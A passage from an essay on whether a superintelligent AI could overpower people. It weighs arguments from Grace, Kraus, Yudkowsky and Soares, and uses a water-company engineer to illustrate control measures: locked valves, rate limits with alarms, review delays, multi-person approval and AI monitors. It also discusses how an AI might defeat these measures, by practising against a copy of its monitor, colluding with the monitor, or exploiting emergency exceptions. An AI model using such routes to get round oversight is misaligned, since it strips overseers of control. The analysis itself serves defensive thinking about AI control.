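Some people erase the distinction by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many different areas. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Patel recalls someone objecting that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. An AI can be better than the engineer at making and carrying out plans and still fail to get past her. If "highly capable" meant "able to achieve its goals", that AI wouldn't count as highly capable, and premise 4 would be true by definition.

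Kraus says that Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. But modern soldiers aren't cleverer than those cavalrymen. They would win because of weapons that many people developed over two centuries, so the comparison fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view at least as well.

Grace similarly compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the world. She adds that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human might therefore have no more power than a very good employee.

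The best reply is that a superintelligence would be more like a whole society than one clever person. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it could think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself within minutes. It could also draw on what people have written down, and Grace herself guesses that AIs would be better than humans at using that knowledge and at working together. This reply is convincing about knowledge but weaker about other sources of power because, as Grace points out, people may not let AIs own property, earn wages or hold positions of authority.

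She also doubts that intelligence generally defeats other advantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. One could object that humans are too alike for such figures to tell us much about a superintelligence, but Grace answers that the gap between mediocre and excellent people is often large. In chess, the gap between the worst and best players may be as big as the one between random moves and amateur play.

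The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, another review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, offers a different comparison. A five-year-old who plans to trap her parents in their room so that she can eat ice cream will fail because she doesn't know what that would take. The reviewer, who is a parent, expects most human plans for imprisoning a superintelligence to be about as good as hers. This is a fair warning about plans that rely on outwitting the AI, but parents also have the money, the keys and a physical advantage, so the comparison doesn't show what better planning alone would achieve. A brilliant prisoner with ordinary guards would be a closer match. Few such prisoners escape from a well-run prison, though that evidence covers only humans.

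Grace's last objection is that the usual case for AI catastrophe would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do far more than any individual, yet people mostly keep the real problems they cause under control. Defenders of the argument can reply that corporations consist of people, who may refuse orders or report crimes, whereas copies of one AI might all go along with its plan. Grace accepts that there may be such differences, but says the argument then needs to mention them. The comparison also shows how people cope with a more capable opponent. A customer who could never out-argue her bank's lawyers relies on courts and regulators much more than on her own stubbornness.

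### Defences that don't depend on the method

The engineer can protect the reservoir even against methods she has never thought of, most directly by limiting access. If the valves open only when someone turns a wheel in a locked building, and no computer is connected to them, nobody can open them by hacking, however ingenious the attack. This assumes that the wheel is the only way to open the valves, that nobody later fits a motor to it, and that the people with keys will keep the AI from using the keys. The company also gives up remote control, which it may want badly during a flood.

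She could limit how fast things can go wrong. Suppose all the reservoir's outlets together can carry only 2% of its water a day. Emptying it would take 50 days, whether the AI used the valves, the pumping schedule or a bribed contractor. If an alarm sounds when the level falls to 90%, the company has 45 days left to act. The alarm responds to the loss of water, so nobody has to work out the AI's method first. It needs a gauge that the AI can't alter, and someone who will respond. It also won't help against harm the company isn't measuring, such as a brief surge of pressure that bursts a main.

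Delay gives people more chances to notice a problem before a change takes effect. If every change to the valves has to wait a week, and a reviewer has a 30% chance each day of seeing what is wrong, the company will catch 92% of harmful changes. The slow chess games also suggest that extra time can help the weaker side a great deal. But if nobody at the company could recognise the harm, as the tenth-century builder couldn't recognise an air conditioner, the daily chance is zero and a longer wait doesn't help. The company also has to decide what to do in emergencies, because an AI could use any exception to the waiting period.

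Requiring several people to agree works against any method that has to fool or pressure each of them separately. If an AI has a 10% chance of getting past each of three people, and the chances are independent, it gets past all three only once in a thousand attempts. But if there is also a 5% chance that something misleads all three at once, such as a report they have all read, the AI's chance rises to about 5.1%. Adding a fourth person lowers it only to about 5.0%. Having one of the three get her information from somewhere else would help much more. Requiring more approvals also blocks more good work. If each person wrongly refuses 5% of sound requests, three people will refuse 14%.

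The defenders can use AI too. Grace argues that we should compare a dangerous AI with people who have the best AI tools, since these tools may close much of the gap. She expects an independent AI to keep a larger advantage in tasks that need rapid reactions than in big decisions that people can make slowly. This is another reason to make valve changes slow. Kraus suggests using cheap, fast language models to read a more capable AI's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. Such a monitor might detect a scheme that no human had thought of, because it can read everything and work continuously without fatigue.

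The company would be assuming that the AI can't fool the monitor or win it over. Judging by the Go results, an AI that could practise against a copy of the monitor might find a trick that works nearly every time. Keeping the monitor's details secret would make this harder. A more basic problem, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, is that nobody knows how to make AIs reliably take the human side, so the monitor and the AI it watches might cooperate. Kraus replies that developers may not need perfect control over their AIs to prevent most of them from colluding. A company could also use monitors from different developers, though monitors trained in similar ways may have similar weaknesses.

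All these measures depend on people keeping them up. The reviewer for The Argument doubts that people would follow even a perfect plan for containing a superintelligence, since many already copy what AIs write and run it on their own computers without supervision. At the water company, a new manager could reasonably conclude that the week's delay wastes time, because he would see its drawbacks but not the attacks it discouraged. The engineer could make the delay harder to drop by asking the regulator to write it into the company's licence, so that the manager would have to explain to an outsider why he wanted to remove it.
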